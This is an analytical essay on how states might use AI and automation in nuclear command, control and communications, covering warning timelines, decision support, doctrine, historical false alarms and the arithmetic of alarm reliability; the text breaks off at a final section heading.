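# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: how states' systems could diverge

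## What does a nuclear command system do, and which parts can a machine perform?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and links through which a state's leaders control its nuclear forces. The system must always carry out a leader's order to use nuclear weapons, even during a nuclear attack, and must never allow them to be used without such an order. Specialists call this the always-never dilemma. Hardened radios and airborne command posts help an authorised order get through. Codes that unlock the weapons and the rule that two people must act together to launch help prevent unauthorised use. The two requirements can conflict, because a crew that needs no code can still fire when communications fail but can also fire by mistake.

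Every nuclear-armed state has a system of this kind. Several are modernising theirs, and some are adding artificial intelligence (AI). The United States publishes more about its system than other nuclear powers do, so most public descriptions of NC3 describe the American one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

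### Functions and parts

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and circulating information about forces, possible targets and events abroad. Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that come before an order. Force direction means carrying out the decision, including through orders to fire, to stop an attack, or to destroy or disable weapons. Force management is the daily work of assigning and training people and of deploying, maintaining and supplying weapons.

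*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides the command system into five parts: personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. The main facility is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which would direct the nuclear forces in war, has another centre in Nebraska, and two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground. The handbook also distinguishes the system's day-to-day layer from a "thin line" of links between the president and the commanders that must keep working through a nuclear war. An AI tool that needs a data centre and a fast network fits easily into the day-to-day layer, but it is much less clear whether it could serve the thin line.

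### An alarm, from sensor to launch crew

Suppose an infrared satellite detects heat from several rocket motors over an adversary's territory. Software generates an alert if the signal exceeds preset thresholds. Computers and analysts then combine the detection with data from other sensors and intelligence reports. Automated displays show the event to officers, who hold a voice conference with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The Department of Defense calls these steps surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

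Officers look for confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, typically a radar that picks up the missiles later in their flight. This is called dual phenomenology. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes two independent sensor systems as a strict condition for an alert. The Department of Defense writes only that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment more credible. A strict rule would stop a single faulty sensor from setting off the process. Under the Department's looser wording, whether a faulty sensor is stopped depends on the judgement of the officers on duty.

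The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near its coasts might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. If the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, detection, assessment, decision and launch must all happen in that time. The *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. In less extreme crises, as Shanahan points out, leaders may have days or weeks.

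Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. After that, pre-programmed systems help staff compose an emergency action message, an encrypted order that the forces can authenticate. It travels by several routes at once because an attack may have cut some of them. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites can reach submerged submarines because their signals penetrate seawater to some depth, but the submarines cannot reply over this link. The E-6B aircraft can relay orders to all three kinds of nuclear force, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if the missiles' underground control centres fail. The crew that receives the message authenticates it, and two people act together to fire.

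### Warning, decision support and targeting

Much of the debate about AI concerns three groups of systems within this chain. Strategic warning systems detect, confirm and characterise a missile attack or preparations for one. American official texts often use "tactical warning" for detecting an attack already under way and "strategic warning" only for detecting preparations. Decision support systems combine information and present assessments or options to commanders and leaders. Adaptive targeting systems revise targets and strike plans during a crisis or war as new information arrives.

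Each part of a nuclear command system supplies information to the next. The warning system reports a launch. Decision-support software calculates trajectories, likely points of impact and the time left, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Targeting staff use both results to revise the list of targets and the weapons they assign to each. After a strike, satellites and aircraft record the damage, and the record goes back into the databases. Errors can pass from one part to the next in the same way. If the warning system classes a harmless object as a warhead, the object appears as a threat in the commander's display and becomes a reason to change the strike plan.

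The planners' arithmetic gives a more exact picture of how warning affects targeting. In the handbook of the Department of Defense, the chance that a weapon arrives and detonates is the product of three probabilities: that the weapon works (its reliability, WSR), that it survives an enemy strike before launch (PLS), and that it gets through the enemy's defences (PTP). Multiplying by the probability that an arriving weapon does the required damage (PD) gives the "damage expectancy":

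DE = WSR × PLS × PTP × PD

With invented values of 0.9 for reliability, 0.8 for survival, 0.9 for penetration and 0.9 for damage, the damage expectancy is their product, about 58 per cent. If the warning system then reports warheads heading for the weapon's silo and the survival estimate drops to 0.2, the expectancy falls to about 15 per cent, and planners will want to fire the weapon sooner or assign the target to another one. A report that a mobile target has driven away also lowers the expectancy, by reducing the damage term. Computers can redo these calculations very quickly for thousands of weapons and targets. The difficulty is that the inputs are estimates, which in a crisis come from sensors and from analysts working under pressure.

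Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used first in warning and decision support, and consider targeting a secondary use. They infer this from official statements and open literature because much of the American system is secret.

### Rules, learned patterns and text

In this field, "AI" refers to very different kinds of software. One is rule-based automation, in which people write the instructions and the same input always produces the same output. The alert threshold in the story above is an example, because the system raises an alert only when the heat signature exceeds a certain level. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred such software because they can predict and verify what it will do.

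Developers create machine-learning software by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing out rules. It can find patterns that nobody knows how to describe in advance, such as the look of a mobile missile launcher in satellite images taken from many angles. But its errors are harder to foresee, particularly on inputs unlike its training data. Mishra and Reiner give Pathfinder as an example of machine learning already close to nuclear warning. NORAD uses it to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture.

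A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including analysis and advice. In NC3 it might summarise intelligence reports and diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension, or draft a comparison of possible responses for a commander's staff. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but one of his reasons does not depend on their quality. States have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered using them in few crises, so a model has very little real experience to learn from. War games and deterrence theory substitute for that experience, but they are themselves guesses about how leaders would behave.

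Some experts appear to contradict each other because "AI" is such a broad term. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, and they count rule-based missile warning as AI. Shanahan writes that he sees no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about whether a warning threshold written in the 1970s counts as AI.

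### What "degree of automation" means

A state can automate some parts of nuclear command more than others, so whether it has automated the whole system is too coarse a question to answer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. In selecting a decision, for instance, a machine might list every option, shortlist a few, recommend one, act on its recommendation unless a person vetoes it, or act without consulting anyone.

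Applied to the three groups of systems, the stages look like this:

| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic warning | Scanning for rocket heat and fast-moving objects | Combining detections; telling warheads from decoys and debris | Choosing whether to raise an alert, and how serious a one | Sending the alert to command centres |
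| Decision support | Gathering warning data, intelligence and the readiness of one's own forces | Predicting impact points; estimating the results of each response | Shortlisting or recommending a response; choosing one | Composing and sending the authorised order |
| Adaptive targeting | Searching for targets and updating their locations | Estimating damage expectancy; ranking targets | Assigning weapons to targets | Sending new target data to the forces |

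The degree of automation is how much of a given function a machine performs. As the table shows, it varies by function, so a single figure for a whole state would be misleading. In American missile warning, sensing and initial alerts are heavily automated, but a commander makes the assessment. In decision support, software composes the order rapidly, but only after a person has chosen. The American system therefore already uses a good deal of automation both before and after the president's decision. A state could go further and remove the person from the decision too. Saltini and colleagues use the term "fail-deadly" for components that treat a loss of communications as evidence of attack and may trigger an automatic response. The usual example is the Soviet-built Perimeter system.

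The scale describes a design better than it predicts how people will behave with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with critics that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real-life observations. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed that automation changes the work of the people who remain. For example, an officer who once compared radar tracks by hand and now approves a computer's summary may be worse at spotting a bad track.

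### The strategic terms

How much this matters depends on what a state fears and plans to do. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, usually because its submarines or mobile launchers would survive. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces and command system, threaten that capability. A state that doubts its forces would survive may adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. It may also adopt predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, sometimes with exceptions.

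Entanglement means that conventional and nuclear missions share weapons, sensors or networks. A satellite that warns of nuclear attack may also help conventional forces find targets, and an enemy who strikes it to stop it helping those forces can seem to be preparing a nuclear attack. Most American NC3 systems serve both missions.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces in peacetime. If AI let a state reliably locate its rival's submarines, it could damage both kinds of stability. The rival would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before losing the submarines, and a reason to build more weapons beforehand.

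### What happens before a human decides

Governments and commanders often describe their policy in terms of human control or a human in the loop. In this debate, human control means a commitment that a person decides on nuclear use, though states define it differently or not at all. A human in the loop means that a person must act before the system proceeds. In a 2025 statement that Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promised to keep a person in the loop wherever an action is critical to informing the president's decision to start or stop nuclear use, or to carrying out that decision. The promise covers the information as well as the order, so it is broader than a promise about the launch alone, but its scope depends heavily on which actions count as critical.

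In the ten-minute case, by the time the president's conference begins, software has discarded some sensor returns as noise, treated others as a single object, predicted where the warheads will land and perhaps ranked the responses. The president can reject every option on the list but cannot choose one that the software left out, or weigh a doubt that it removed before anyone saw it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes the problem worse under stress. Shanahan also warns of the opposite error, where leaders dismiss a sound machine assessment on instinct, which he thinks could be equally calamitous.

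Saltini and colleagues describe people who can catch mistakes, including analysts who verify automated outputs and targeting officers who review changes before anyone acts on them. They also concede that short timelines leave much of the calculation to pre-configured software, so these checks are probably weakest when a mistake would do the most harm. AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside the command system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to write a routine report on conventional forces, and that report might later feed an assessment that nuclear planners rely on, with no indication that the analyst used a model. Shanahan therefore wants US security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

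## Why would states automate to different degrees?

A government deciding how much of its nuclear command to automate cannot quickly change most of the circumstances that affect the decision. These include whether an enemy's missiles would take thirty minutes to arrive or five, whether the government's own missiles are in silos the enemy can hit or in submarines the enemy cannot find, and whether its leaders trust their generals or fear a coup. Each of these differences supports a prediction about which states will automate more, and some of the predictions conflict.

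### Thirty minutes and five minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs an American response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. A satellite detects the missiles' heat one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If they report medium or high confidence, officers spend the next five minutes reaching the president and connecting whichever advisers they can find. The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president for about a minute. The president can deliberate from minute 10 to minute 17, while ground radars pick up the missiles and confirm the attack. Checking the president's identity and sending the order takes until minute 20. Launch crews need two more minutes, and the American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian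 warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

Blair's estimate of seven minutes for deliberation may be too high. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, after officers had ruled out a false alarm and reserved enough time to launch. The end of Blair's timeline agrees better with a 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), which estimated that American Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

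India and Pakistan have far less time. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated missile flight times between likely launch sites and cities in the two countries. A missile fired over a shorter distance also flies more slowly, so the flight time shrinks only with the square root of the distance. For the unpowered part of the flight, their approximation comes to

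T ≈ (2 / v) × √(R × d)

where d is the distance, R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and v is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.18 km per second). For the 581 km from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi, the result is just under six minutes. A minute for the powered ascent and another for re-entry bring the total to about eight. An attacker can shorten the flight by choosing a lower, flatter path, which cuts a 600 km flight to about five minutes.

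An Israeli-made radar that India has imported could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch, according to Scientific American. The next step, interpreting the sensor data, took American and Soviet teams about two and a half minutes, Himal Magazine reported. The table combines these figures with Blair's and assumes that sending and authenticating an order takes as long in South Asia as in the United States.

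| Step | Intercontinental missile (27–30 min) | Neighbour's missile (8 min) | Neighbour's missile, low path (5 min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min 50 s | 1 min 50 s |
| Assessment | 3 min | 2 min 30 s | 2 min 30 s |
| Consultation | 6 min | no time | no time |
| Decision | 7 min | no time | no time |
| Sending and authenticating the order | 5 min | needs 5 min, has 3 min 40 s | needs 5 min, has 40 s |
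| Firing the missiles | up to 5 min | no time | no time |

A small force with few crews might send its orders faster than the United States does. But *Scientific American* also described a false alarm that American scientists took eight minutes to rule out, as long as the longer South Asian missile flight. Even perfect software would not help much. If it assessed the radar track and delivered the order instantly, a prime minister facing the five-minute missile would have about three minutes to decide and get the country's own missiles launched. In *Night of Murder*, Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either country's prime minister before the missile arrived.

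Mian and colleagues concluded that any response to such a warning would have to be "predetermined and automatic", and that a launch-on-warning posture of this kind would carry a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. States whose geography gives them less warning are therefore likely to automate more, but only if they intend to fire before the enemy's warheads land. A state can also respond to short warning by giving up on firing in time, and by hiding or dispersing its weapons so that enough survive.

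### Whether a state can afford to wait

Even in Blair's American timeline, the land-based missiles set the deadline. Submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first warheads have landed, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the launch. A president who relied only on submarines and bombers would not have to decide by minute 17.

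In 2018, Congress asked for a study of how to give the president more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) carried out the study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the US government funds. They concluded that a country with survivable forces loses less by waiting until after a large attack to respond, so the decision is less urgent. They still advised keeping the option of prompt use, which they think strengthens deterrence.

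*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mainly forecasts that states less sure they could retaliate after an attack will be more likely to automate. Automation offers speed, but brittle software and automation bias raise the risk of accidents. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from the extra speed and has good reason to avoid the risk. A state that fears losing its weapons or command posts in a first strike gains more, so it may accept the risk. It might automate its warning, the selection of some targets or parts of the launch process, or it might deploy nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The paper does not predict that every insecure state will do all of these.

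The argument also applies to how a state sets its alarms. Let F be the extra harm from launching on a false alarm, and M the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds F / (F + M). If F and M are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If most of the state's weapons would survive an attack, so that M is only a ninety-ninth of F, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and leaders are unlikely to calculate this way in a crisis, but the example shows why a secure state would tune its system to avoid false alarms, while an insecure one might tune it to avoid missing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials have worried more about a missed attack and American officials more about a false alarm.

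One objection to the prediction that insecure states will automate more is that automation is only one remedy for a vulnerable arsenal. A state can also build submarines or mobile launchers, harden its silos, or authorise officers in advance to retaliate. Its choice depends on what it can afford and whom it trusts. Secure states also have reasons to automate. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning and better displays for the president because these would leave more time to think. The prediction is more plausible if it is about which steps a state automates. Secure states would use machines mainly to gather and analyse information, which lengthens deliberation, while insecure states would be more tempted to let machines select or carry out a response, which shortens or replaces it.

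Horowitz and colleagues use "autonomous systems" to mean rule-based systems unless they specify otherwise, which is narrower than today's AI. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature for nuclear operations. It has improved a great deal since then, so their expectation that cautious bureaucracies would avoid it is now less well supported. The argument about motives does not depend on the type of software.

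### What doctrine adds

A state's nuclear doctrine may influence how it uses AI, but states with different doctrines may share some priorities. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network (ELN), Saltini (2023) expects a state with a no-first-use pledge to concentrate on early warning, rapid response and accurate delivery of a counterattack. A state that allows itself to use nuclear weapons first might concentrate on early warning and rapid decision support. Because both lists include early warning and speed, a researcher could not infer a state's doctrine from the presence of AI in its warning system.

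When a state plans to retaliate is a better guide to its reasons for automating than a no-first-use pledge, which is compatible with both launching on warning and riding out an attack. A state that launches on warning needs fast detection and assessment above all. One that rides out the attack can tolerate slow warning, but afterwards it must find out which of its forces have survived and get an order to them over damaged networks, so its reasons to automate are strongest in communications and damage assessment.

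### Trust in subordinates

The always-never dilemma, which the political scientist Peter Feaver applied to new nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992–93), also helps explain divergence. Specialists use "positive control" for measures that ensure weapons can always be used when ordered, and "negative control" for measures that ensure they are never used without authorization. Feaver distinguished two ways of balancing them. Under assertive control, leaders keep the ability to release the weapons, for example by withholding the codes, so the weapons stay unusable if communications fail. Under delegative control, the crews already have what they need to fire, so they can still do so if the leaders are dead or cut off.

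Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, accepts the distinction but objects to sorting states into two permanent groups. He argues that every state delegates at some point, if delegation means giving crews the physical ability to use the weapons, with or without the authority to do so. States differ in when they delegate. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War because it was confident in its procedures and personnel. Narang thinks that Pakistan and North Korea would probably delegate early in a crisis, before an enemy could destroy their communications, and that China would wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early delegation in a crisis makes unintended nuclear use more likely.

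Predelegation and automation both settle a decision in advance, but predelegation relies on an officer and automation relies on a program. Leaders who trust their officers therefore have less need for automation. Those who don't can keep warheads apart from missiles, which slows any response, or look for a machine that needs fewer people. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a handful of loyal agents could control them. If so, the most assertive leaders could be among the most interested in automation, even though they seem the least likely to give up control. They would still have to trust the engineers who write and maintain the software, and an intruder might alter it.

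Narang's point about timing also applies to automation. A state could keep an automated function switched off in peacetime and activate it in a crisis, as former Soviet officers say was the plan for Perimeter. A description of the state's peacetime system would then understate how automated that system would be in a crisis.

### Equipment and technical capacity

A state's equipment and engineers limit how much it can automate. Old systems are hard to connect to new software, but officers know how they fail. Saltini expects the need to replace ageing equipment to create pressure to add AI quickly, since a state already rebuilding its networks can design them around AI. A state building its first warning network has even more freedom in its design, but less experience of false alarms to draw on.

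The states with the strongest motive to automate are often the least able to do it well. Narang notes that few states can afford anything like the redundant American network, and that those with new or small forces may have unreliable communications. These states also have the most reason to doubt that they could retaliate. The United States has a large AI industry and a secure second strike, so it can automate a great deal but has less need to automate the riskiest functions. A poorer state might want a machine to assess attacks but be unable to build a good one. It might instead use a simple rule, such as treating a lost connection as a sign of attack, which needs no machine learning and may be more dangerous than a sophisticated system. Anyone forecasting automation from AI spending alone would miss this case.

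Relations between the armed forces and industry also differ from state to state. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to bring civilian technology into military use, while the United States separates the civilian and military sectors more clearly. The Russian state directs military development and can keep funding it, but Saltini reports that sanctions and emigration have weakened the country's commercial AI sector.

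### The case for convergence

These differences may matter less than they seem to, because every state that watches for missiles must detect hot rocket exhaust and small, fast objects, and the same kinds of algorithm suit those tasks everywhere. Rivals also watch one another. Saltini found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) fear that an adversary will put advanced AI into its forces first. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, describes Russia and China as modernising their arsenals while bringing AI into their militaries.

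Saltini's strongest evidence is a table of how official sources and experts in these five states describe the uses of AI. Every state has an entry for early warning, intelligence and surveillance, decision support, targeting and secure communications. The ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to review the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and Saltini reviewed the American documents.

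The table is good evidence of common interests but weak evidence of common systems. All the Russian entries come from experts rather than official sources. Under early warning, the official American and Chinese entries mention a need for better warning but not AI. The British and French governments barely discuss AI in connection with nuclear weapons, so many of their entries concern military AI in general. The categories are also so broad that almost any modern military would want something in each of them. For example, two states can both want AI for decision support when one wants a clearer map and the other wants a ranked list of strikes.

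Rivalry does not always lead to imitation. Saltini points out that a state might instead counter a rival's AI by other means or change its own doctrine. In ELN exercises with experts from the five states, many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both early warning and data analysis.

Shared physics is the strongest reason to expect states' systems to converge, but it applies only to detection. States are likely to use similar software to pick a missile out of the background because the task is similar. They have more room to differ in what happens after detection, which depends on how long the missile takes to arrive, whether the state's forces can survive it, and whom the leader trusts.

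### What the public evidence can show

Testing any of these predictions would require knowing how automated each state's system is. The United States publishes much more than the others, so a count of published examples may make it look like the most automated nuclear power simply because it is the most open. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Saalman (2026) found that American official sources cover the subject most extensively, with China a distant second and Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all. Her American examples include diagnostics for communications equipment, aircraft maintenance and the use of OpenAI models at national laboratories, most of which are only remotely connected to launch decisions.

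Saalman therefore relies more on technical, media and industry reports, which she considers more evenly available across the three countries. These reports allow a fairer comparison of what each country's engineers are exploring, but neither a procurement notice nor a journal article shows that a nuclear command centre uses the software it describes. A procurement notice shows only that some office wanted a tool, which may never have worked or may serve conventional forces. A journal article is weaker evidence still, because its author may have no connection to a weapons programme or may be describing another country's. Chinese technical journals, for instance, often examine American advances.

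Theory alone cannot make up for missing evidence. Feaver reasoned deductively because reliable data on new nuclear states' command systems were scarce. Almost three decades later, Narang wrote that scholars still infer many states' command systems from their nuclear strategies, and admitted that he was "most guilty" of this. If an analyst infers a state's command system from its doctrine, a match between them is not evidence for a theory that links the two.

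Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and it publishes almost nothing about how it would control them. Its territory is small, so its leaders might doubt that their forces would survive an attack and might want to automate for that reason. Its industry built the missile-warning radar that India bought, which suggests that it could automate a great deal. But Narang describes a Cold War strategy in which Israel would have readied or demonstrated a weapon only once it feared for its existence, as it reportedly did in the 1973 war. Under that strategy, Israel would have less need for an instant response. Without public information about the present system, outsiders cannot tell which consideration has mattered more.

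## Can machine learning make missile warning more reliable?

A missile warning system can miss an attack or report one that isn't happening. Nobody knows how often today's systems would miss an attack, because no country with such a system has ever come under nuclear attack. There have been many false alarms, though, and their causes show what better software could and could not fix.

### Heat first, then radar

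An infrared satellite can follow a missile only for the few minutes its motor burns, so computers must project the rest of the missile's path from what the satellite recorded. A ground radar, which detects objects by the radio waves they reflect, can follow a missile after the motor has burnt out, but only once the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon.

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning can use up almost half of a long-range missile's flight. During the Cold War, American infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the early radars gave about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Missiles launched from submarines leave much less time. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, which made a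 White House military aide "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" before impact.

Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm a warning is worthwhile because a natural event that triggers one kind rarely triggers the other. False alarms have come from sunlight reflected off clouds, which can look like a rocket motor in infrared but gives no radar echo, and from the Moon, which gives a radar echo but does not look like a rocket motor.

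A system sensitive enough to catch every launch also detects many harmless events. In their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that American officers held to evaluate warning data between January 1979 and June 1980. The officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 147, roughly one every four days, about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

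### Four alarms and their causes

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the system gave the warning a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the rising Moon. Accounts differ on whether officers calmly checked the system or came close to panic. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks. The 99.9 per cent figure presumably reflected only the sources of error that the designers had thought of, which did not include the Moon.

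On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed an all-out Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. The National Security Archive says popular accounts distort this by blaming someone who loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars within minutes, and neither showed an attack.

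The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., when Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no plausible order of attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

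A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Engineers then added a software check to recognise the error. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the check did not immediately identify the error when it recurred on 6 June.

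The lasting remedies were quite simple. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, and it built a separate test centre for $16 million so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, GAO expected these changes to prevent the same failures but warned that no system could cover every exception. GAO later testified that false events had continued.

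On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. He judged the warning a false alarm, mainly because the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Outside analysts think the Sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up near the autumn equinox so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Soviet designers had chosen a viewing angle meant to keep out background sunlight. A program that should have filtered out such reflections also failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Petrov's job was to report on the warning, and others would have decided whether to launch, so popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war probably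 overstate his role.

### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

These officers were sceptical partly because they did not expect an attack that day. Stanford professor Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

An illustrative calculation shows how much expectations matter. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If p is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance after one:

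P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

On a quiet day, p might be 1 in a million. A million such days would contain about one attack and a hundred false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis, p might be 1 in 1,000, and an alarm from the same detector would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. The table shows the effect of adding another sensor of equal quality.

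| Evidence | Quiet day (1 in a million) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | about 1% | about 91% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | about 99% | over 99.99% |
| Two alarms from sensors with the same errors | about 1% | about 91% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | about 0.01% | about 9% |

Real sensors are probably neither fully independent nor fully dependent. If the second sensor repeated 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms, two alarms on a quiet day would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack, instead of the 99 per cent for independent sensors. In 1979 the screens at three command posts matched, which looked like confirmation, but they were all showing the output of the same computer.

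By the same arithmetic, if machine learning cut the detector's false alarms tenfold, an alarm on a quiet day would still mean only about a 9 per cent chance of attack. Having fewer false alarms would help officers, but an independent sensor would help much more.

### Where machine learning could help

Missile warning still relied mainly on rule-based software in 2025, according to Mishra and Reiner. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could compare a new infrared signature with those of known missiles launched from the same place, and combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence.

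Work on both ideas is under way in the United States. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by examining each object's speed, shape and altitude. It also reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts might miss. These are still projects and plans, so they don't yet show that machine learning reduces false alarms in operation.

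Telling warheads from decoys is harder. In space there is no air to slow lighter objects, so a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path until they re-enter the atmosphere. Software has to look for small differences in temperature, spin or radar reflection, and machine learning is well suited to combining many such faint clues. But it needs examples of the opponent's decoys, which the opponent keeps secret and can change. In missile warning, mistaking decoys for warheads or the reverse would mostly distort the estimated size of an attack. Size still matters, because Petrov judged his alarm to be false mainly because it showed so few missiles.

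Machine learning might also detect preparations for an attack, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases or an unusual number of submarines going to sea. Evidence of preparations would change p, the chance of attack before any alarm in the illustrative calculation. If the software mistook a military exercise for preparations and officers believed it, their estimate of p would move from the quiet-day column to the crisis column, where the same false alarm looks 91 per cent likely to be real.

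The most promising use of machine learning may be checking the sensors. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Because sensors run every day, developers have plenty of data on how they normally behave and do not need examples of a nuclear attack.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

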